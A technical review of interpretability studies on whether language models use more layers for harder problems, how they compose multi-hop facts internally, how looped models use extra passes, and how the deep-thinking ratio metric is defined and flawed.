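These definitions can be fragile. For DeepSeek's 1.5B model, the KL estimate is layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME, but layer 1 on GSM8K. The model can't have come close to its answer after two layers on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, since the overlap estimate for the same task is layer 23. The likely cause is the threshold, which is half the maximum divergence. If the divergence drops from 30 at layer 0 to 14 at layer 1, it is already below the threshold, even if the prediction is still far from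 final. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the logit-lens ones.

Training on long chains of thought didn't increase effective depth either. On GSM8K, all three measures gave slightly lower estimates for DeepSeek's 32B version than for the base model. Hu and colleagues attribute its better reasoning to the longer text it writes rather than to more work per token.

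### One-word answers to family stories

A solution to a math problem can run to hundreds of tokens, most of which need no calculation. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task that has a one-token answer. Its short stories describe a chain of family relations. If Ana has a son, Ben, and Ben has a sister, Cleo, the model has to complete "Cleo is Ana's" with "daughter". That story takes two hops, and the longest in the main test take ten. Since the model can't write out any steps, it has to work out the answer within its layers.

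Researchers tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories of each length. At each layer, they used the logit lens to check whether that layer's top predicted word was correct.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, and it never rose far. In several larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the rise began several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is the best evidence that models without special training use more layers for harder problems.

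Part of the gap could come from the models' lower accuracy on long stories. Suppose that, for stories of any length, accuracy reaches a tenth of its final level at layer 20, half at layer 22 and all of it at layer 24. If final accuracy is 80% for short stories and 20% for long ones, accuracy passes 15% by layer 22 on short stories but not until layer 24 on long ones. On a graph, long stories would seem to need two more layers, even though the two curves have the same shape.

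The final layer isn't always a reliable end point either. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right word first up to 50% of the time in its middle layers but only 10% in the final layer, where it often ranked a blank first. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on.

### When information moves between words

To see when the models combined the relations, Curth and colleagues used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the altered story again, but restored one token's original state at one layer. Let D be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. The score is

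recovery = (D patched − D altered) / (D original − D altered)

with negative values set to zero. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the altered one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that its information hasn't yet spread to other tokens. High recovery at the last token means that the information has already arrived there.

In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average when the stories originally contained only brothers and sisters, but not when the relations were more varied.

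Curth and colleagues count this as using more layers to combine information, but the extra layers come at the start of that process. If a model starts combining information sooner on a harder story, the average layer it uses for this may move toward the beginning of the network. People who say that hard problems need deeper layers usually mean the opposite. A longer story also tends to have more tokens after the changed word, and each can pick up that word's information, so text length could account for some of the earlier spread.

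### Fine-tuning makes models more adaptive

The evidence is clearer in models trained on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here only in the attention parts. With either method, the models learned to solve new stories of up to ten hops.

In the fully fine-tuned models, correct answers became readable in later layers for long stories than for short ones, especially in the larger models. Low accuracy can't easily explain this gap, since these models solved stories of every length they had trained on. The LoRA models did not show this gap under the logit lens. Patching gave a more positive result for both kinds of model. In longer stories, information started to mix in earlier layers and reached the last token in later ones. A depth score could easily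 miss this pattern, because the average layer may stay the same when a process starts earlier and ends later.

The fully fine-tuned models adapted most, but when Curth and colleagues tested them on stories of 11 to 15 hops, their accuracy fell, while the LoRA models kept theirs. The fully fine-tuned models also lost the ability to model ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 14.2 to more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning, but only to about 14.5 after LoRA.

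Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers for ten hops has none left for an eleventh. That is plausible, but full fine-tuning on so few stories could also have produced a method that works only for the lengths in the training set. The longer stories are an imperfect test because they contain more brothers and sisters, who often don't change the answer, and may allow other shortcuts. Still, a model can use more layers for harder problems without having learned a more general way to solve them.

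### Later turns of agent tasks

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, make the strongest claim that models adapt how they use their layers. They studied models working as agents on research, programming and table tasks, where the models alternate between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. In a detailed example with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, few layers depended strongly on one another in the first turn. By the fourth turn, strong dependencies ran through most of the network, and layers 10 to 45 influenced later predictions much more.

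Cui and Luo interpret this as a response to more complex reasoning. But the model's input also gets longer with every turn, and their measure is sensitive to length. They skip a layer from some position onward, compute the same relative change in later layers as Csordás and colleagues, and keep the largest value over all positions. A maximum tends to grow with the number of positions it covers. If each position independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a strong effect, the chance of finding at least one would be 39% with 500 positions and more than 99.9% with 8,000, even if the model processed every token exactly as before.

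Cui and Luo checked two other explanations for the pattern. It appeared in two separate samples of tasks, so it doesn't depend on the choice of examples. It also appeared when Qwen3 processed text that another model, MiniMax-M2, had written, so it doesn't depend on a model reading its own output. But in both checks the context still grew from turn to turn, and Cui and Luo report no comparison of early and late turns at equal length. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the pattern comes from harder reasoning or longer text.

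Cui and Luo also report a measurement that doesn't use this maximum. The cosine between a layer's contribution and the residual stream changed sign from layer to layer more often in the fifth turn than in the first, which they interpret as repeated correction. This makes it less likely that the maximum explains everything they found. But the later turns also contain different material, such as code and tool output, which could alter the cosines.

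Their estimates of effective depth don't help with this problem, because they compare kinds of task rather than turns. The estimates also depend on the definition used, as Hu and colleagues found. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct on programming tasks, they are 42%, 92% and 94% of the model's layers.

### Answers that a different set of layers could reach

Another way to study difficulty is to search for the layers a model could use to solve a problem. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, did this for four models by skipping some layers and repeating others until the model got a problem right. Among problems that a model already solved, 71.9% could also be solved with a shorter sequence of layers. The share of solvable problems that required skipping or repeating layers generally rose with difficulty.

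That rise follows almost automatically from the models' lower accuracy on hard problems. When the ordinary model fails more often, a larger share of the successes has to come from an altered one. Qwen3-8B solved 42.3% of the easiest problems with its normal layers and 92.4% with the best program found, so 54% of the solvable problems needed a change. On the hardest level the figures were 8.6% and 44.2%, so 81% needed one. The rise doesn't show that the ordinary model relied on more layers when it succeeded.

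A search that tries many programs and keeps any that gives the right answer will also keep some that do so by luck. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the search on six models. They confirmed that easier questions can use shorter programs and that harder ones need more repeated layers. But when a program corrected a wrong answer, undoing one of its changes usually brought the mistake back.

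Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a program for each problem, and reported higher accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues found that this gain came only from repairing the format of the answers, and that one fixed program for all questions did better. When the prompt already kept the format correct, the network's first choice in every model was the normal sequence of layers. So extra passes through some layers can help with hard problems, but neither team has shown that a model can predict which problems need them.

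### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the number of tokens in each answer. When a model writes out a solution, a harder problem may take more steps without any one step being harder. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 558 tokens for MATH problems with one equation and 839 for those with seven or more, which is about 50% more forward passes. The relationship was weak for individual problems (rank correlation 0.22), but it shows that a model can add computation by writing more tokens when the depth of each pass is fixed.

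Averaging over tokens hides what little adaptation there may be. If 6 tokens in a 300-token solution depend on ten more layers than usual, the average for the solution rises by only 0.2 layers. Curth and colleagues make this criticism of both earlier studies. It applies well to Hu and colleagues' study, but Csordás and colleagues say they keep the largest effect at any token. With that method, easy and hard problems can end up with similar scores if even an easy solution contains one token that depends unusually strongly on late layers.

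The difficulty labels are another weakness, because problems that people find hard may not be hard for a model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B solved 23.2% of the problems at level 3 and 25.8% at level 5, the level labelled hardest. It was also the only model that didn't need altered programs more often as the level rose, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch between human and model difficulty. Comparing HellaSwag with AIME is even less controlled, because HellaSwag covers everyday situations and AIME covers mathematics, so any difference could come from the subject. Similarly, single words can settle late because they are rare rather than hard.

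Hard problems aren't a fair test of adaptation either if the model can't solve them, because it may settle on a guess after the same number of layers as for an easy problem. Without a chain of thought, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH fell from 45.5% for problems with one equation to 15.4% for those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it stayed between 82% and 88%. So most single-pass measurements of depth at the hardest level will come from problems the model got wrong. Curth and colleagues' patching has a similar weakness, since they kept every story in which the answer changed, whether or not either answer was right.

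*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that got 48% of its attempts at the hard problems right. The study measured how many main directions the model's states covered as it wrote a solution, using one layer three-quarters of the way up the network. This number distinguished the easiest MATH problems from the hardest with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. So easy and hard problems can differ clearly in the states at a single layer, and such a difference doesn't imply that the model used more layers for the hard ones. Longer solutions also supply more states, which could by itself raise the number of directions.

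Different measures can give different results for the same models and task. Curth and colleagues applied two of the earlier measures, the relative size of each layer's contribution and its cosine with the residual stream, to their own family stories. In the models without fine-tuning, the differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent, although the logit lens had shown a gap in some of these models. After fine-tuning, the cosine differed clearly with story length. These measures can apparently detect strong adaptation but may miss weak adaptation.

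The results of Csordás and colleagues could also differ from those of Cui and Luo because of how each was calculated. The depth score divides by the total effect, so the same percentage increase in every layer's effect cancels out. Cui and Luo don't divide by the total, so if a longer or harder text made every dependency 50% stronger, they would see much more activity throughout the network.

The results may not hold for newer designs. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the total size the same. With standard pre-layer normalization, the loss worsened from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. With full attention residuals, where each layer can draw directly on all earlier outputs, it improved from 2.751 to 2.718. A version that groups the layers into blocks to save resources did best at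 20 layers. Some designs therefore benefit more from additional layers, and those models might also gain more from adapting the number of layers they use to each input. But these are average losses, so they don't show whether any of the models used more layers for harder inputs.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would vary the number of serial steps and hold the rest of the problem constant. For example, every story could have ten sentences about family relations, with a question that requires two, four or eight of them. The stories would all have the same length and similar words. The model would answer with one token, so it couldn't work through the steps in a chain of thought.

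The researchers would need a model that answers at least 90% of the questions correctly at every level of difficulty. They could fine-tune one with LoRA if necessary, but they should report results from before and after fine-tuning, because it can create the adaptation. Comparing only a weaker model's correct answers wouldn't be enough, because the few hard questions it got right might be the ones with a shortcut.

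A second task should require as much information but fewer serial steps. For example, the model might have to determine whether any of two, four or eight named people is a grandmother, when the story gives each person's role directly. It could check all the people at once. If the model used later layers for this task too, the cause would be the amount of information rather than the length of the reasoning.

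To measure depth, researchers could copy the last token's state from one story into another with a different answer, one layer at a time. The state contains enough information to determine the answer by the first layer where copying it reliably makes the model give the first story's answer. The model could still have some calculation left to do, so researchers should also skip each later layer and record how far accuracy falls. In both tests, they should average over the same number of stories at each difficulty level instead of taking a maximum.

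A model might need only a few more layers for the hardest stories, because with the doubling method described by Merrill and Sabharwal, combining two relations takes one round and combining eight takes three. If the measured layer typically varies by about five layers from story to story, 20 stories per level would give a standard error of 1.6 layers for the difference between two levels, which is too large to detect a two-layer shift reliably. With 500 stories per level, the standard error would be about 0.3 layers.

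If the model uses more layers for problems with more steps, adding steps should make the answer become fixed at a later layer and make later layers matter more, except in the task that the model can do in parallel. If neither changes while accuracy stays above 90%, the model probably uses the same range of layers for two steps as for eight.

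## Whether reasoning steps follow the order of the layers

To complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If computation in later layers is deeper reasoning, the second step should run in later layers than the first. Researchers have found this order for some questions, but models also answer many two-step questions in ways that don't require it.

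### From Dallas to Austin

The model has to produce the answer at the last token, "is", but the city's name is one token earlier. On the most direct two-step route, the feed-forward part of some layer a looks up the state at the "Dallas" token and adds "Texas" to that token's residual stream. Attention in layer b copies this to the last token. The feed-forward part of layer c then combines "Texas" with the request for a capital and raises the logit of "Austin". The layers must satisfy

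a < b ≤ c

Attention reads only what the other tokens' streams contained when they entered that layer, so layer b must come after layer a. The feed-forward part runs after attention, so c can be the same layer as b, and two layers are enough in principle.

If the second step uses the result of the first, it must happen in a later layer, because information can't move back to earlier layers within a forward pass. Experiments have to establish whether the model uses "Texas" at all. It could have memorized that Austin goes with Dallas. It could also take both steps at the "Dallas" token, which comes after "capital" and "state" in the prompt, and send only the answer to the last token.

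Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, each of which often stands for one recognizable idea. The researchers then traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed Texas was also active.

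They checked this account by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence that a representation of the state can determine the answer, and therefore that part of the second step runs after the first. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on Texas and how much on the shortcut, because these interventions can push features well outside their normal range. The method also doesn't explain why the last token attends to the right place, because it takes the model's attention patterns as given. The researchers say their tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the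 prompts they tried, so Dallas may be an unusually clear example.

### Where the middle entity appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same order in an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find a middle entity, John Lennon, before it can answer "Yoko Ono". For each model, they removed the prompts it could still answer when the song or the word "performer" was missing.

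To read the internal states, they used a method called Patchscopes. It copies a state into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model (layers) | Middle entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Middle entity, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
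|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, John Lennon appeared at the song title before Yoko Ono appeared at the last token. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention between these two tokens, seven layers at a time, to find the layers where the answer depended on it. Together, this test and two other methods detected relevant information passing to the last token in 78–97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first step and later layers resolve the second.

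The averages fit this account imperfectly. In the three Llama models in the table, the answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the middle entity did. If the last token received "John Lennon" and then looked up the spouse, his name should have become readable there first. Patchscopes didn't find every name in every case, so the averages cover different questions, and the order could be an accident of which names were readable. Alternatively, the song-title token, which comes after "spouse", may have sent the answer to the last token.

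Patchscopes can also decode a name before the model has computed it. The copied state passes through further layers, which might retrieve "John Lennon" from a state that represents only "Imagine". The tuned lens can make the same kind of error.

### Second steps that start too late

When the models could produce both facts separately but failed to combine them, the first step often finished later than in the successful cases. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average, compared with 8.9 when the model succeeded. Biran and colleagues suggest that by then the remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second step. For example, a model that stores "the capital of Texas is Austin" only in layer 5 can't use that fact if it doesn't identify Texas until layer 12.

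They tested this by back-patching, which copies a token's state from a later layer into an earlier layer of a second run. The early layers can then use information that the later layers computed. For 32–66% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

That range is the most that back-patching could repair if the best pair of layers were chosen for each question. The researchers counted a success if any pair worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Luck is unlikely to produce many correct names, but they acknowledge that the result doesn't give a usable method. It does suggest that many failures came from which layers did the computation, since the model already had the necessary facts and weights.

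Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The models saw every fact on its own, but the two-step training questions used only 95% of the facts. The models learned to answer new two-step questions when the *second* fact came from this 95%. When it came from the other 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the models could state that fact by itself.

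The logit lens and patching pointed to a cause. By layer 5, the models had found the middle entity of a two-step question. But on a single-fact question they had already found the answer by that layer, so the upper layers only had to convert it into an output, and a simple linear map reproduced almost everything those layers did. Training on single facts had therefore never taught the upper layers to look up a fact about a middle entity.

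This may also explain a result with larger models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Their success with mixed pairs is good evidence that they actually combined the facts, because they can't have memorized an answer that depends on an invented fact. The failures suggest that late layers can perform a second step only with facts that training has made available there, which is a much narrower ability than deeper reasoning in general.

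### Shortcuts and parallel solutions

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took two steps. If a training text mentions Scarlett Johansson together with the United States, a model may name that country when asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year she was born, without finding the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues' filter is weaker, since a model may produce a memorized answer only when the prompt is complete.

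Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that how a model reaches its answer varies between tasks with the same formal structure. They gave Llama 3 3B tasks of the form g(f(x)) and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value f(x). When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish answer. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often answered correctly without the logit lens showing the director.

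The logit lens can miss a value that is present, but Patchscopes and an intervention gave similar results. The direct route was most common in tasks where roughly the same shift led from each input's vector to its answer's vector (r² = 0.65). For those tasks, the model may have learned the whole relation as one step. The presence of a middle value was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so models can answer correctly by either route.

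Alternatively, the model may work on both parts of the question at once. If information about Texas adds 3 to the logits of "Austin" and "Houston", and the request for a capital adds 3 to the logits of "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Albany", then "Austin" has 6 and the other three have 3 each. Among these four words, softmax gives "Austin" a probability of about 87%. Neither contribution identifies the answer by itself, but the model can compute each one without first computing the other.

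In the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit, suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged, and suppressing the Dallas features left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, so those two branches ran in parallel. Only the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin was serial. A model with this circuit therefore needs fewer serial steps than there are things to work out.

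### Composition at earlier tokens

Models can also do much of the computation for a word before they reach the last token preceding it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word of the second line, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

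The model had chosen "rabbit" several tokens before writing it. The layer at which "rabbit" becomes readable at the last token would therefore show when the choice reached that token, not when the model made it. The same is true of a two-step question if the model has already combined the facts at an earlier token.

Layer order still limits what this can achieve. If the model retrieves "Texas" at one token in layer 8, it can't use that result at a later token before layer 9. But it can look up unrelated facts at different tokens in the same layer, so a question with many parts may need little more depth than a simple one. Curth and colleagues' family stories may be an example, because information moved out of the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer.

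### Answers that appear before the middle step

If models always worked through a chain, the middle entities should become readable before the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with Patchscopes on questions of two to four steps that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They compared the first layer at which the first middle entity was readable at the subject's name with the first layer at which the answer was readable at the last token:

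| Steps in the question | Cases with both names readable | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues argue that early feed-forward layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant ones. On their account, a step-by-step chain is the most common pattern of recall but not the only one. A model may also retrieve a likely answer directly from the wording of the question while it is still finding the entities that link the question to the answer.

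This challenge to layer order is less serious than it looks from the percentages. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first middle entity at 5.6, but after a filter removed irrelevant readings, the averages were 5.8 and 5.9. In GPT-J, the other model in the study, the unfiltered averages followed the expected order even on four-step questions.

Readings from early layers are also noisy. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common names, such as those of countries, almost at random from these layers. They ran it three times per question. If each reading had a 5% chance of containing the answer by accident, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 readings from the first five layers contained it. Longer questions might have common names as answers more often, so chance alone could produce more inversions for them.

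The causal evidence also differs between models. Corrupting early states near the end of the question did a lot of damage in GPT-J, and more on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, where the inversions were clearest, the same corruption did much less damage than corrupting the subject's name. So the early answers in Llama may be real but have little influence on what the model eventually writes.

### How many steps models manage without writing them

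Newer models can combine more facts in one pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer at once, with no written reasoning. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. The two best models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with filler, a count from 1 to 300:

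| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model tested did much better than chance on four steps. These were the leading models at the end of 2025, so the limit may be higher now. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop that model from reasoning in writing. He thought there was a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated those figures.

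Dependent steps were harder than parallel ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, but only 36% when it then had to name the element with that atomic number. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but naming an element from its number is easy by itself, and Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of single steps right. Most of the difficulty must come from using a number the model has just computed to look up another fact.

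A shortage of layers probably isn't the main reason. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The model evidently has enough layers for four simple dependent lookups. Recalling stored facts in the middle of a chain seems harder, as one would expect from the experiments by Biran and by Zhang.

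The effect of filler supports this. A filler token passes through the same layers as any other token, so it can't lengthen the longest chain of dependent layers. It can only let the model do more work in parallel. Filler alone nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy on three-step questions, so the model must have had enough layers for many of the questions it failed without filler.

### Training a model to use its depth

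Ordinary pretraining may do little to make a model build long chains of reasoning steps across its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. In the four examples they inspected, these models, unlike Llama, used later layers for later steps. The pattern was clearest in MoEUT, which repeats the same layers, so a skill learned for an early pass is also available in a later one.

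Models trained only on the answers also used more of their depth. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict the questions as well spends part of its capacity on numbers that nobody could predict. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT and a standard transformer, each with about 244 million parameters, had these accuracies:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
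|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT had the best result when trained only on answers, but when both models also learned to predict the questions, MoEUT did worse than the standard transformer despite using more of its depth. So using later layers for later steps doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize better. But the contrast with Llama shows that transformers can learn to arrange a calculation in layer order, and that the training data and objective affect whether they do.

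### Extra loops in language models

Looped language models also apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token. In the simplest design, each loop transforms the state left by the previous one:

h(t+1) = f(h(t))

Here h(t) is the state after t loops and f is the whole block. Models such as Ouro work this way, while others, such as Huginn, also feed the prompt into every loop. In principle, the first loop could find Texas and the second could find Austin using the same stored facts.

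Zhang and colleagues replaced their model's eight separate layers with four layers that ran twice. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions whose second fact had appeared in training only by itself, and was 84% when both facts had appeared only by themselves. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy on the same two tests was 79% and 66%. After the first pass, the state for the middle entity was also more similar to the vector the model uses for that entity as an input word (a cosine of 0.68, compared with 0.35 without looping). The second pass could therefore process the entity much like a word in the prompt.

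It is less clear that general-purpose looped models use their loops this way. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the report that introduced Ouro, compared models trained with one, two, four and eight loops. At all but two model sizes, benchmark scores rose with the number of loops. The models may have used the extra loops to take more reasoning steps or to make better predictions from the same steps.

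Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined the internal states of four such models. In three of them, the states quickly approached a fixed point, a state h* for which

h* = f(h*)

Once a model reaches a fixed point, another loop returns the state it started with, so it can't carry out a new step. Ouro was the exception, because its states kept drifting. The researchers also found that each loop often repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once across all its layers. A layer in the third loop may therefore do the work of an early layer, even though dozens of layers have run before it.

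Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded the prediction after every loop in eight models. This is more reliable than using the logit lens on an ordinary middle layer, because every loop, including the final one, ends at the same point in the network. In six of the models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer had already reached their final top choice after the first loop. Later changes in probabilities mostly made that choice more certain. The number of times the top choice switched per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest MATH problems.

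These averages have the same weakness as the earlier ones for written solutions, because most tokens in a solution need no difficult step. For each token, the model could also use earlier text it had written with all its loops, so the results don't show that it could solve the problems with one loop. A single loop can also involve a lot of computation, since in the larger Ouro models it has 48 layers, as many as the largest GPT-2.

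By contrast, only 33% of answer tokens in Huginn, whose loop has only four layers, had settled after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 loops for 90% to settle. Counting its four unlooped layers, that is 36 to 48 layers, about the depth of many ordinary models, so Huginn may need more loops because each one is so short. Its top choice also switched more often on arithmetic with longer numbers, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers. This hints at extra steps, but Huginn would also switch more often if it were merely less certain about larger numbers.

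Extra loops can also make a model worse. Ouro was trained with four loops, and with six the smaller version's accuracy at predicting the next token of a math prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that one additional loop was best for its coding model, because each further loop brought a smaller improvement but had the same fixed drawback. It also found that looping and written reasoning complement each other, and suggests that writing divides a problem into steps while the loop improves the representation used in each step.

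The difference from Zhang and colleagues' models probably comes from training. Their models had to answer two-step questions with a single token, so a second lookup directly improved their performance. A model trained on ordinary text can usually predict the next word without a second lookup, and it can write out an intermediate result when it needs to. Looping makes the same facts available for a second lookup, but the model still has to learn to do it.

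## What a single depth score can support

The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) reduces what happens across a model's layers, over a whole answer, to one number. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Wei-Lin Chen, Liqian Peng and colleagues, University of Virginia and Google, February 2026) presents this ratio as a direct measure of thinking effort and reports that answers with a higher ratio are more often correct. The paper's summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, compares the layers to the floors of a building, where easy words are finished on the ground floor and difficult ones are revised all the way to the top.

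The ratio gives some information about which answers are right, but the evidence that it measures thinking is much weaker, partly because of how the researchers define it.

### Calculating the ratio

For every token a model writes, Chen and colleagues decode each layer with the plain logit lens. They compare the decoded distribution q with the final distribution p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

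D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy, and (p + q)/2 is the average of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. (The paper doesn't name the base, but it tests a threshold of 0.75, and with natural logarithms D could never exceed 0.69.)

The settling layer c is the first layer where D is at most 0.5. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if

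c ≥ ⌈ρL⌉

where L is the number of layers and ρ, the depth fraction, is 0.85. The DTR is the share of an answer's tokens that meet this condition. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, they are the tokens that settle in layers 31 to 36.

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If the final prediction is practically certain of one word, and the lens gives that word a probability of x, the formula reduces to

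D = 1 − ½[(1 + x) log₂(1 + x) − x log₂ x]

D reaches 0.5 when x is about 29%, so a token can count as settled on "13" while the lens still gives 71% to "12".

Here are invented values of D for four tokens in a ten-layer model:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
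| but | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| + | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |

With ρ at 0.85, the deep region starts at layer ⌈8.5⌉ = 9. Only "13" settles there, so the DTR is one in four, or 25%.

### Revisions after the settling layer

In the row for "but", the decoded prediction comes close to the final one at layer 4, moves away, and returns only at layer 10. To make their notion of settling strict, Chen and colleagues replace D at each layer with its lowest value so far. However, this running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as D, so using it doesn't change the result. The token "but" still counts as settled at layer 4, even though its prediction later changes more than any other in the table.

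The top-ranked word can change from one layer to the next. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10. In the Python example from Elhoushi and colleagues, "range" lost its lead and later regained it.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires D to stay below 0.5 in every later layer. "But" then settles at layer 10, and the DTR in the example doubles to 50%. In three models trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1, 46–76% of all tokens counted as deep under this rule. By comparison, two sample answers from GPT-OSS-120B published by Chen and colleagues have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%. The rule may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ, and Yauw and colleagues include the rescaling step that the original paper's formula leaves out.

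By Chen and colleagues' definition, lowering the depth fraction ρ widens the deep region, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged. They mistakenly write that a lower ρ reduces the ratio because it restricts the region to a narrower band of layers. If ρ falls from 0.85 to 0.8 in the example, the region starts at layer 8, "+" is counted along with "13", and the ratio rises from 25% to 50%.

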